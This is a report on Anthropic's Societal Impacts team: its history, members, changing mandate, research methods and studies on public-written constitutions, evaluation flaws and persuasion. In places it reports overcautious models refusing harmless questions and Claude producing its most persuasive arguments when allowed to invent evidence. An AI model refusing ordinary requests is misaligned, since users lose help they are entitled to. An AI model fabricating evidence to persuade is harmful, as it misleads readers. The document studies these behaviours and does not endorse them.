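# Anthropic's Societal Impacts Team: Origins, Organization and Methods

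## What is the Societal Impacts team, and what is it asked to do?

The Societal Impacts team is a research group at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. It studies how AI affects people, individually and collectively, and publishes what it finds. Deep Ganguli, previously research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, started the team and leads it. In a profile for The Verge, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) counted nine people on the team, in a company of more than 2,000, and found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. Ganguli told Field that the team's job is to find "inconvenient truths" about AI that technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and to share them with the public and Anthropic's leadership.

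Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that gave safety clearer priority. It is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good. Its main product is Claude, the name of both a family of language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks) and the assistant built on them. The newest models in Anthropic's *Announcements*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November 2026. Ten days later, the company's shares began trading. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put its market value after the first day at $1.75 trillion and noted that shareholders would now press it for profits. When Ganguli's team looks for unwelcome facts about Claude, it is therefore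 studying a product that a great deal of shareholders' money depends on.

### Three ways to study what AI does to people

Suppose someone asks Claude whether to leave a steady job and start a business. A researcher who wants to know how Claude's answer affects people like this can look in three places.

One is the model. In a model evaluation, the researcher writes a set of questions or tasks, gives them to the model and scores the answers. A hundred versions of the job question would show how often Claude simply praises the plan, a sign of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher sees every answer in full and can run the same test on the next model. But no real user takes part, so the test's value depends on how well the researcher guesses what people will ask. The team worked this way around the time of Claude's release, according to Field.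 The first paper there by Esin Durmus, who joined in February 2023, was about whether chatbots' opinions fairly represent views from around the world.

Deployment data, the records of how people use a released product, let the team observe that use instead of guessing at it. The team's main tool is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude summarises large numbers of conversations and sorts them into groups, and the researcher sees the groups instead of the conversations. The groups range from large, predictable ones, such as developing web and mobile applications, to narrow ones, such as dream interpretation or crossword hints. The team can use the tool to learn how many people bring Claude their career decisions and what help they ask for.

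There are far more conversations than anyone could read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation non-profit METR each used the tool on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the conversations involved people handing consequential tasks to the AI. The record stops when the user closes the chat, so nobody can tell from it whether the person left the job or was glad of it later. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be".

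The team also asks people directly, through surveys and interviews. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude set up to conduct research interviews. People from 159 countries answered in 70 languages, and *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents the results. One respondent, a lawyer in Israel, uses AI to save time reviewing contracts but worries about losing the ability to read them alone. A log of contract reviews would probably not reveal that worry. However, interviews give researchers only people's own accounts, and those who choose to take part may differ from those who ignore the invitation, which is known as self-selection bias. These interviews also leave out people who never use Claude, however much AI may affect their work.

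The team can combine these methods. For Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, it compared the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users with their use of AI. People's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This association may arise because deliberate use improves people's wellbeing, or because people who are doing well find it easier to use AI deliberately.

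### How Anthropic has described the task

Anthropic considered effects on society from the start. Its launch announcement, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, invited applications from people who wanted to combine safety research with building larger models "while thinking about societal impacts". The announcement did not set out a programme for this.

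A programme followed on 8 March 2023 in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long essay on the company's strategy. In a short passage near the end, under the heading "Societal impacts and evaluations", the company called critical evaluation of its work's potential effects on society a key pillar of its research. It pointed to three finished pieces of work:

- a paper on how models that improve predictably overall can still surprise their makers with particular abilities, and how people might misuse those abilities
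- a study of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) that probed models of different sizes for offensive output
- a finding that language models can reduce bias and stereotyping in their answers when told to

The company was also working to evaluate and reduce harmful behaviour, predict how people might use AI systems, and study the systems' economic impact. Anthropic intended the results for policymakers, outside researchers and its own work on AI policy.

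Nearly all of this concerns the model, and users appear only as something to predict. This fits the date, since Anthropic released Claude that same month and had little usage to observe. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the essay, professed "zero faith" in the societal-impacts programme, but allowed that this might come from not knowing the right people at the company. The essay gave outsiders little basis for judging the programme, since it set out topics and intentions but did not explain who would do the work or what would happen to awkward results.

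The essay did not name a team either. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a statement from some time after July 2023, names Societal Impacts, listing it with Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, and Trust & Safety (now Safeguards).

By late 2025 the emphasis had moved from the model to its use. On 29 November 2025, Anthropic's *Research* page described Societal Impacts as "a technical research team that explores how AI is used in the real world", working closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. The team's own page in this period set out two strands of work. The first, "sociotechnical alignment", covered which values a model should hold, how it should act when values conflict, and how people use and misuse AI. The second was policy relevance. The team often chose questions that policymakers cared about, believing that trustworthy research would lead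 to better policy.

The description changed again in 2026. In the November version of the team page, Anthropic wrote that the team measures Claude's effect on "how people think, work, and relate to one another" and uses the results to improve the company's models and products. Anthropic listed wellbeing, reasoning and relationships as the team's subjects, which the team studies through large-scale research on people's interactions with Claude and interviews about their experience. The team promises to publish what it learns and to support outside researchers who study the same questions.

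Anthropic made this change between 25 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Research* still had the old sentence, and 11 November, when the team page had the new text. (These are separate parts of the website, and the company may have edited one before the other.)

The two most important additions are studying the effects of Claude's use and the duty to improve Claude. Counting how many people ask Claude for career advice describes use, but measuring the effect of that advice requires some idea of how those people would have fared without it. Deployment data alone cannot show that, so the new mandate commits the team to harder research than the old one did. Anthropic had already mentioned reducing harmful behaviour in the 2023 essay, but changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements now make up half of the team's stated purpose. Most members had already told Field in 2025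 that they would like the company to use their research more in its models and products.

The new text no longer mentions policymakers, the Policy and Safeguards teams as partners, "sociotechnical alignment", or the team being a technical one. Economic impact, which was on the 2023 list, now has its own team. The wording of a web page is limited evidence of what the team does, though. Anthropic's 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, still promised recruits regular collaboration with the safeguards and policy teams, as well as with interpretability and fine-tuning (the further training that shapes a finished model's behaviour). It also asks for evaluations of whether Claude's responses are safe and in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. This is close to the old question about values, in different words. The audience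 Anthropic puts first has clearly changed, from policymakers in 2023 to Claude's users and the staff who build it in 2026.

### Neighbouring teams

Several other groups at Anthropic do work that an outsider could easily take for that of Societal Impacts.

- Alignment works on the model more than on its users: Anthropic has it study the risks of AI models, train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and develop the character of the assistant.
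- Safeguards sets and enforces limits on how people may use Claude, through the policies, evaluations and detection systems that Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms*, a job advert, lists, while Societal Impacts has no enforcement role in its mandate.
- The Frontier Red Team looks for the most that a model can do, above all in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, as Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains, where Societal Impacts looks at what people ordinarily do with it.
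- Economics has the effects on individuals, firms and whole economies, and Anthropic's *Economics* puts the Anthropic Economic Index, a running series of data on the work people do with Claude, at the centre of its work.
- Public Policy is not a research team: it represents the company's positions on matters such as model transparency, export controls and energy costs, which Anthropic listed when it enlarged the team in March 2026.

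These borders are loose in practice. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to find how often AI undermines users' own judgment about beliefs, values or actions. Its method and subject closely match the Societal Impacts mandate, yet Anthropic files it under Alignment. Societal Impacts studies user wellbeing, which is also a responsibility of the policy designers in Safeguards. Safeguards does a kind of research too. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes how that team and outside experts test Claude on topics that the company's usage policy covers. The Societal Impacts description still includes "how people work", although Economics now studies jobs.

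This makes the team's output hard to measure from outside. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* listed 30 posts under Societal Impacts, 28 under Economics and 50 under Alignment, but these counts depend on how the company labels shared work.

### Timeline

- 2021: Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Ganguli joined at about this time and began the societal-impacts work alone.
- Spring 2022: Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and kept it for safety research.
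- February 2023: Durmus joined Ganguli.
- March 2023: Anthropic published its core views on AI safety and released Claude to the public.
- December 2024: The team published its account of Clio.
- February 2025: Anthropic launched the Economic Index, which grew out of the team's research.
- September 2025: The team published its first analysis of how businesses use Claude, having covered only consumer use before.
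- December 2025: Nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in interviews; Anthropic published the results in March 2026.
- January 2026: Anthropic published the study of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations.
- March 2026: The company brought Societal Impacts, the Frontier Red Team and Economic Research together in the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark.
- August 2026: The three outside research groups' results from Claude usage data became public.
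- Between late July and 11 November 2026: Anthropic rewrote the team's mandate around effects on people and improvements to Claude.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq.
- 2 December 2026: The team published its study of wellbeing among about 2,000 Claude users.

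## How did the team begin, and whom did it hire?

The team began with an offer from a friend. Deep Ganguli was still at Stanford, trying to anticipate how AI would change society, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The language model could do things Ganguli had thought beyond AI. OpenAI's researchers had also measured how performance improved as models grew, and they found no sign that progress would soon slow. According to Field, Ganguli tried to picture the effects on society five years ahead and decided that he wanted to help shape how the technology developed.

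Jack Clark, who had left his job as OpenAI's policy director to help found Anthropic, gave Ganguli the chance. Clark wanted him to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people", in anything from private conversations to relations between states. This was more an aim than a research plan, since it left open what to measure and how to tell whether an interaction had been positive.

Ganguli studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, then took a doctorate at New York University in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to explain how brains process information. He had not trained as a social scientist, but he had already been last author, usually the senior position in computer science, of a February 2021 paper on the capabilities, limitations and societal impact of large language models.

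### An uncertain starting date

The month Ganguli joined Anthropic is unclear. In December 2025 Field quoted him on his "whole four years" at the company, which suggests he joined in late 2021 if he was not rounding. He also co-wrote *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2021, so he had probably joined by then.

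It is also unclear when the team got its name. Anthropic did not name a team in its March 2023 essay on safety. By April 2024, it had posted a job notice for a "Research Scientist, Societal Impacts". Anthropic cited work from October 2023 in the notice, so the notice dates from that month or later. The name therefore became public between March 2023 and April 2024, although staff may have used it earlier. In the same notice, Anthropic described Ganguli's February 2022 paper on how large models can surprise their makers as an example of "our work", thereby treating the team as having existed a year before it had a second member.

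For that first year or more, Ganguli was the team's only member, but he collaborated with colleagues. He was first author of all three finished projects that Anthropic cited in the 2023 essay, and he supplied evaluations for several papers that others led. The company was small enough to make this collaboration easy. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls about forty people on two cramped floors in San Francisco's Financial District when he started in late 2022, though he was writing from memory four years later.

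### From one member to nine

Esin Durmus, the first hire, arrived in February 2023, a month before Anthropic released Claude. Alex Tamkin followed within months. Saffron Huang, who worked with the team from outside that year, remembers it as just Durmus, Tamkin and Ganguli. Huang had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that aims to give the public a say in how society governs AI. In March 2023 she and her co-founder approached Anthropic about working together, which led to an experiment in which members of the public proposed rules for a chatbot. She joined the team in 2024.

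Kunal Handa joined the team after sending Tamkin an unsolicited email. Handa was a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts and had noticed that Tamkin was asking similar questions about computers.

By December 2025 the team had nine members and Anthropic had more than 2,000 staff. If Vendrov's forty people were most of the company in late 2022, the team grew ninefold while the company grew about fiftyfold, and the team's share of the staff fell from roughly one in forty to fewer than one in two hundred.

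Field introduces seven people who worked on the team in 2025. The table adds details of Huang's career from the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Saffron Huang*, and details of some members' projects from Anthropic's published credits.

| Member | Training and earlier work | Work on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ganguli | Engineering and computer science; doctorate in computational neuroscience; research director at Stanford | Founder and leader |
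| Esin Durmus | Computer science and linguistics, with an interest in how people sway each other's opinions online | Whose opinions chatbots express; the value judgments Claude makes |
| Alex Tamkin | Research on how computers learn concepts | Misuse of Claude; moved to Alignment in 2025 |
| Saffron Huang | Applied mathematics and computer science at Harvard; DeepMind; the UK AI Safety Institute; the Collective Intelligence Project | Led the interviews with 81,000 Claude users |
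| Miles McCain | Research engineering | Built Clio; emotional support and companionship; sycophancy |
| Kunal Handa | Graduate research on how babies learn concepts | Economic effects; students' use of Claude; designed Anthropic Interviewer |
| Michael Stern | Interests across safety, security, engineering and policy | Economic effects; putting Anthropic Interviewer into the Claude app |

Most of them can program, and several had also studied people, such as how infants learn or how arguments spread online. None of the seven members Field introduces has a listed background in economics or sociology, although the team was by then publishing on the labour market. The other two may have had such training. Stern called the group a "lovely mix of misfits" and said that he had always had trouble fitting into a single role.

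### Team science

Ganguli chose this mixture on purpose. He believes in what he calls "team science," in which people with different training and perspectives work together on one problem. In his experience, universities tend to have people with the same training each working on their own problem. He tried to encourage team science at Stanford but sometimes struggled because the university's structure did not suit it.

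Ganguli's view fits the company's. In its job adverts, Anthropic describes the most valuable AI research as "big science", in which the whole company works on a few large projects, and compares the field to physics and biology. Ganguli also emphasizes variety in academic backgrounds, which large projects don't necessarily require.

The first test of Anthropic Interviewer, published in December 2025, is a good example of how this works. The team wanted to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. Anthropic listed what each of the 13 authors did:

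- Handa led the project, built the prototype, ran the interviews, analysed the answers and wrote the results up.
- Durmus helped to design the experiment, and Jane Leibrock contributed to all of the methodology.
- McCain was one of two leaders on the technical infrastructure beneath the prototypes.
- Stern managed the schedule and led the work of building the tool into the Claude app, which three engineers carried out.
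- Huang ran the public pilot that followed.
- Jerry Hong led the visual design, and Stuart Ritchie helped to frame and write the report.
- Tamkin commented on early versions, and Ganguli guided the research.

Building the interviewer and offering it to Claude's users took product engineers and designers, whom few university departments could spare for one student's project. Without them, a doctoral student could still have interviewed a few dozen professionals and written a good thesis. Even at Anthropic, Handa did much of the research alone, according to the credits.

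### The pitch to recruits

Handa and Huang both had offers to attend graduate school at MIT when Ganguli was recruiting them. Ganguli told Field that when he asked each what they wanted to achieve in a doctorate, they described "all the things that my team was working on". He replied that at Anthropic they could do that work with engineers, designers and product managers, whereas at a university they would mostly work alone. Both chose Anthropic. McCain said he found the pitch so convincing that he never seriously considered an academic career.

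Ganguli also values access to usage data and to privileged information inside the company, which may be the hardest part of the offer for a university to match. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on how people use AI. Academics can rely on the analyses those laboratories choose to publish, or on public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups narrowed the gap, but the groups could not work the way its staff do. Staff researchers revise their questions about the data over several weeks, while the outside groups had to test theirs on a public dataset first, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

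Pay presumably attracted recruits too, though Ganguli does not mention it in his account. In 2025, Anthropic offered research scientists on the team $280,000 to $425,000 a year. Field adds that stock could be worth millions more, and that many people in the industry are already rich enough to choose jobs for other reasons. Durmus said that a healthy culture and a good purpose matter more to her than "a lot of money". That may well be true, but it is hard to test because the job offers all three. The story of the pitch also comes from Ganguli and people who accepted, and candidates who turned him down might describe it differently.

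### What recruits feared to lose

Handa and Huang worried mainly that academics might be freer to publish findings that make AI companies look bad. Ganguli answered that, in his experience so far, the team could publish such findings. However, the team's work is subject to Anthropic's approval, unlike work at the universities and nonprofits that most members came from.

Someone who joins a company may also lose control over what to work on. Anthropic told Vendrov, for example, that he could help set its strategy for beneficial deployment (putting AI to socially useful purposes). Within weeks he found that the company had already made most of the decisions, in favour of revenue-generating uses such as automated customer support. His memoir is about his own unhappy months in a junior job and does not discuss Ganguli's team, so it shows only that a job at Anthropic in this period could fall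 short of a recruit's expectations.

The Societal Impacts team seems to have had more freedom to choose its projects. Field found that executives rarely assigned them and that members often decided what to study next based on what they saw in the data. The team's later job adverts suggest that new recruits can expect less of this freedom. Around the start of 2024, Anthropic wanted someone "comfortable creating your own research agenda". By January 2026, it was looking for people who could take direction and contribute to the team's priorities "rather than needing to pursue a predetermined research agenda". This change is normal in a growing group, but it weakens the argument that a recruit could do a doctorate's worth of personal research there.

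### Which skills the team looked for

The same adverts show how much the team wanted social scientists. In the early one, the work was mostly testing models: writing probes for traits such as fairness, building sets of evaluations, and sometimes comparing how people behave with and without AI. Anthropic asked for experience with machine-learning experiments, a background in data science or a similar field, and an interest in AI policy, but not for training in social science.

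In 2025, Anthropic named the economy, wellbeing and education as the team's three main areas. It wanted researchers who had combined quantitative methods, such as measuring patterns across many conversations, with qualitative ones, such as interpreting what people say in interviews. It also wanted expertise in at least one of the team's fields, which included economics, health and wellbeing, education, alignment, and evaluation methods. An applicant with expertise in alignment or evaluation methods could still qualify without having studied people's lives in depth.

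Candidates still needed to know Python, have experience building evaluations and be able to fine-tune language models, and Anthropic expected them to write and debug their own code. An experienced ethnographer or labour economist who could not program would have struggled to qualify. In practice the team wanted engineers who knew a second subject or social scientists who could do engineering work.

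The two adverts from early 2026 emphasised engineering again. Anthropic posted the first on 21 January, for a scientist in the team's "Models Research Pod", a subgroup that studies Claude's behaviour and then tries to improve it. Candidates needed a technical background, while experience in societal-impacts research was "a plus but not required". Pay had risen to between $350,000 and $850,000. Anthropic posted the second, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), on 6 March. The engineer's main task was to build and maintain the systems behind studies such as Clio and Anthropic Interviewer, so that researchers could run large experiments reliably. The engineer would also "ship changes" to improve Claude based on the team's research.

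Two adverts don't show that the team had lost interest in social science. A named subgroup implies that there were others, and those may have hired differently. The team also had less need for economists once the economists had their own team. In March 2026 Anthropic described the staff of the new Anthropic Institute as machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists, but that description covered three research teams, and Anthropic did not say how many of each worked in Societal Impacts.

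The team also seems to have borrowed people from the rest of the company for its study of 81,000 interviews. Anthropic credited 25 authors in March 2026, only six of whom are among the seven people Field introduced. Some of the other 19 may have been the team's unnamed members, but that is far too many for all of them to have been. Huang led the project, designed and ran the analysis and wrote the article. Chelsea Larsson, Jane Leibrock and Matt Gallivan helped design the survey and the experience of taking part, Shan Carter led the data visualisation, and Jake Eaton ran the editorial side. Borrowing colleagues lets a small team take on very large studies, but it also makes the team depend on people who have other work to do.

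### Too many ideas and too little time

Most members told Field they were short of time and resources. They had more ideas than they could pursue, and the team's broad scope led them to take on too much. Tamkin mentioned the effort of coordinating "when you're 10 times the size as you were two years ago". Tamkin was presumably referring to the company, since the team had only about tripled in size since 2023. Finishing a report could mean talking to a dozen people and fixing twenty errors while trying to get enough sleep.

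The team came into the office five days a week and sometimes worked late, although Anthropic's job adverts ask staff to spend at least a quarter of their time there. Members went to the gym together and took day trips to the beach, and Ganguli sometimes skipped evenings out because he already saw his colleagues more than his family. Field thought this closeness made it easier to disagree. Members talk of a "cone of uncertainty" when they are unsure what their data mean, and McCain helped install a traffic cone with googly eyes in the office as a reminder.

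Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the office visit, so the warmest descriptions call for some caution. The complaints about workload are easier to believe, since members had little to gain from making them in front of those staff. They also fit with Vendrov's memory that, in the company's earlier days, he told his manager he had no time for the projects he believed in, and the manager advised him to work more hours.

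More staff would not solve all of this. In August 2026 Anthropic described its pilot with outside researchers as demanding to run and slow by an AI laboratory's standards, and expected both problems to make it hard to expand. Some of the time and effort went into legal and privacy reviews of everything the researchers received. A larger team would still have to carry out those reviews because they protect Claude's users.

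### Leadership and staff in late 2026

Ganguli was still helping to direct the team's research in March 2026. In the credits for the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic thanked him, Clark and Stern for feedback, direction and organisational support. That month Clark, the friend who had recruited Ganguli, became head of the Anthropic Institute, which took in the team.

There is less evidence for the rest of the year. The team's web page, *Societal Impacts*, listed no leader or members on 24 November 2026. Nothing there suggests that Ganguli has left or been replaced, so he is probably still in charge.

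Only Tamkin is known to have left the team. By the time Field's article came out in December 2025, he had moved to Alignment to look for new ways to understand Anthropic's models and make them safer for users. Durmus, Huang, McCain, Handa and Stern all co-wrote the March 2026 study, but Anthropic did not say which teams they were on. Handa and Stern had both worked on economic questions, so either could have moved to the economists' team by then.

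The team was still active in December 2026, when Anthropic credited it with the study of wellbeing among Claude users. The count of nine members is now a year old, and the team's present size is unknown. Ganguli had told Field that he wanted to expand soon, and both positions advertised in early 2026 have since closed, but they may have closed without anyone being hired.

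## What did the team study before it could see how Claude was used?

In its first years, the team tested models and tried to predict from the results how people would use the models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained the reasons for this work in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, more than a year before Claude's release. They argued that developers can forecast how good a large model will be overall, but not which specific abilities it will have.

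### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. When developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power together, the loss falls along a smooth curve that they can calculate in advance. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80% right. Someone who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect the large one to add so well. Ganguli and colleagues compared the problem to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a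 single day's weather.

Part of the jump comes from the scoring, because an addition counts as right only if every digit is right. If we assume the model gets each of three digits right or wrong independently, those scores correspond to getting a single digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time, so the underlying skill may have grown more steadily than the scores did. But someone using the model needs the whole answer, so the surprise still matters to a company deciding whether to release it.

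Another reason to expect surprises was that people can type anything into a language model, so its makers may not learn of an ability until someone happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked.

Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task that they thought no language model should do: predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared Anthropic's models with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. Anthropic's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt gave defendants' race, the model falsely predicted reoffending about 2.2 times as often for Black defendants who did not reoffend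 as for white defendants who did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.9, though COMPAS made these false predictions more often for both groups. Nobody had built the models for this task, and both their ability to do it and their bias grew with size.

The policy argument followed from combining the two halves. Scaling laws make large models a fairly safe investment, since a company can estimate what a bigger one will cost and how much better it will be. Companies would therefore keep building and releasing models without knowing all that they could do. Ganguli and colleagues proposed five responses:

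- give academics and governments enough computing power to study large models themselves
- get better at red teaming, and publish the methods
- try out new kinds of oversight, such as company boards with members from civil society, alongside regulation
- build better tools for evaluating models
- find out how often abilities appear suddenly, and why

Training a leading model then cost between $1 million and $10 million, far less than the $5 billion governments had spent on the Large Hadron Collider.

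Over the next two years the team worked mainly on model evaluations. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys. They found that its answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. To study discrimination, the team had a language model write prompts for 70 kinds of decision, varied the demographic details, and found that Claude 2.0 favoured some groups and disadvantaged others in certain settings.

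### Rules for a chatbot from 1,000 Americans

If a model's answers lean towards some people's opinions, someone has to decide whose values it should have, and at Anthropic that was largely the staff. The company trains Claude with Constitutional AI, which uses a list of principles called a constitution. During training, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then steers Claude towards the kind of answer the grader picks. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company acknowledged that this gave its developers an "outsized role" in selecting Claude's values.

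Huang's nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), saw a way to involve the public in the same method. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explained that written principles offered a direct way to steer a model, so the public could in theory write them. The two organisations tried this in 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail.

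A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in the pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not meet, such as keeping the AI up to date with the news, which left 275 statements.

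To choose among these, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it produced two, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement *s*, the researchers multiplied the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree:

group-aware consensus(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.81 and pass. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group but only 70% of the smaller group would score 0.70 and fail, even though about nine in ten people overall agreed with it.

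*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the process as more democratic but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly answers this objection. The larger group could not impose a rule that the smaller one disliked, but a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group could still lose every vote.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers knew that training worked with a document of about that length, so they took the public's top 95. This cut-off had no democratic basis. They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for the grader. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

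About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to say what the AI should do, while Anthropic's more often said what it should avoid. Some proposals, such as one that AI should be an ordained minister, failed because few people liked them. Others failed because the groups disagreed, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The method therefore produced rules on which Americans already agreed and left out the conflicts on which a company might most want guidance. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between the rules.

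Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance.

The public's model also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model declined political survey questions more often, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. A representative sample of Americans had chosen its rules, but they had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their opinions.

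The human ratings are less clear. In 2023 Anthropic reported no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the two models. In the later paper, Huang and colleagues reported a barely statistically significant difference in harmlessness, but they labelled the scores inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which model did better. Either way, the difference was small, equivalent to raters preferring one model about 53% of the time.

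Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the public's model followed any particular rule, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test constitutions, still described this as an open question more than a year later. Both models also trained on the same set of prompts, which may have limited the effect of some rules. A rule about disability, for example, can have little effect if few of the prompts make it relevant. Anthropic admitted that using one set was probably a mistake. According to Field, the company made some changes after comparing the public's constitution with its own.

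### What the team thought was wrong with its tests

Thirteen days before Anthropic published this experiment, Ganguli and three colleagues warned against trusting such results too easily. In Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), they described what had gone wrong with each method the company used.

They began with MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Anthropic used on the two models above. It covers 57 tasks and gives a single accuracy score. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Some questions had wrong answers marked as correct or had no answer. The questions might also have been in the models' training data, and laboratories ran the test in different ways, some of which raised scores. A lead of two or three points over a competitor's model could therefore mean very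 little.

The social bias test, BBQ, caused more trouble. Its scores run from -1 to 1, and zero means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored zero because they were not answering the questions, but the staff took the scores as progress until a colleague who had helped to create the test asked whether the models were answering at all. Anthropic called the results "technically unbiased" but "completely useless". The public's model later did better on the same test. For that experiment, the researchers reused the controls from their earlier published work, which gave them at least some protection against repeating the mistake.

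Outside tests did not solve these problems. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors, took so much engineering to run that Anthropic gave up on it, and one of its evaluations had a bug. Stanford's HELM needed less work from Anthropic, but its developers gave every model questions in the same format. Claude had been trained on a different format, so it sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers.

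To get closer to real use, Anthropic paid people to talk to two models at once and choose the better response. These ratings depended on how creative and motivated the raters were. They also exposed a conflict between Anthropic's two measures, helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help. A similar conflict arose in the constitution experiment, where early models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses. The researchers had to give harmlessness less weight in training.

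Ganguli and his co-authors wanted governments to fund research into what makes a good evaluation, and to prefer one good test to ten weaker ones. Most of their criticisms concern whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, not whether its questions resemble the ones people ask. Even a perfect version of MMLU would not have helped with the second problem.

### How persuasive was Claude?

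The team's persuasion study went further than scoring answers, because it measured how a model's writing affected the people who read it. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published on 9 April 2024, Durmus and five co-authors used a simple procedure:

1. A participant read a claim and rated their support for it from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support).
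2. They read an argument of about 250 words in favour of the claim, by either a person or a model.
3. They rated the claim again, and the difference between the two ratings was the argument's effect.

The study had 3,832 participants and used 56 claims, two opposing ones on each of 28 topics. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration or whether to regulate emotional AI companions, because they expected those opinions to change more easily. For each claim, three people wrote arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Five versions of Claude also wrote arguments, each from four prompts. One prompt asked for logical reasoning, and another allowed the model to invent facts and sources. As a control, some participants read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly changed, which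 suggests that participants were not changing their answers at random or just to please the researchers.

The human arguments had the largest average effect, but the difference between them and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was not statistically significant. Newer versions of Claude were more persuasive than older ones, among both the small, cheap models and the large ones. The effects were modest, and most participants either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

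The most troubling result was that the prompt that let Claude make up evidence produced the most persuasive arguments overall, so readers may have trusted made-up evidence. The main comparison with humans doesn't show this because the researchers averaged the results from all four prompts. Someone willing to lie could have persuaded people more effectively with Claude than its average score suggests.

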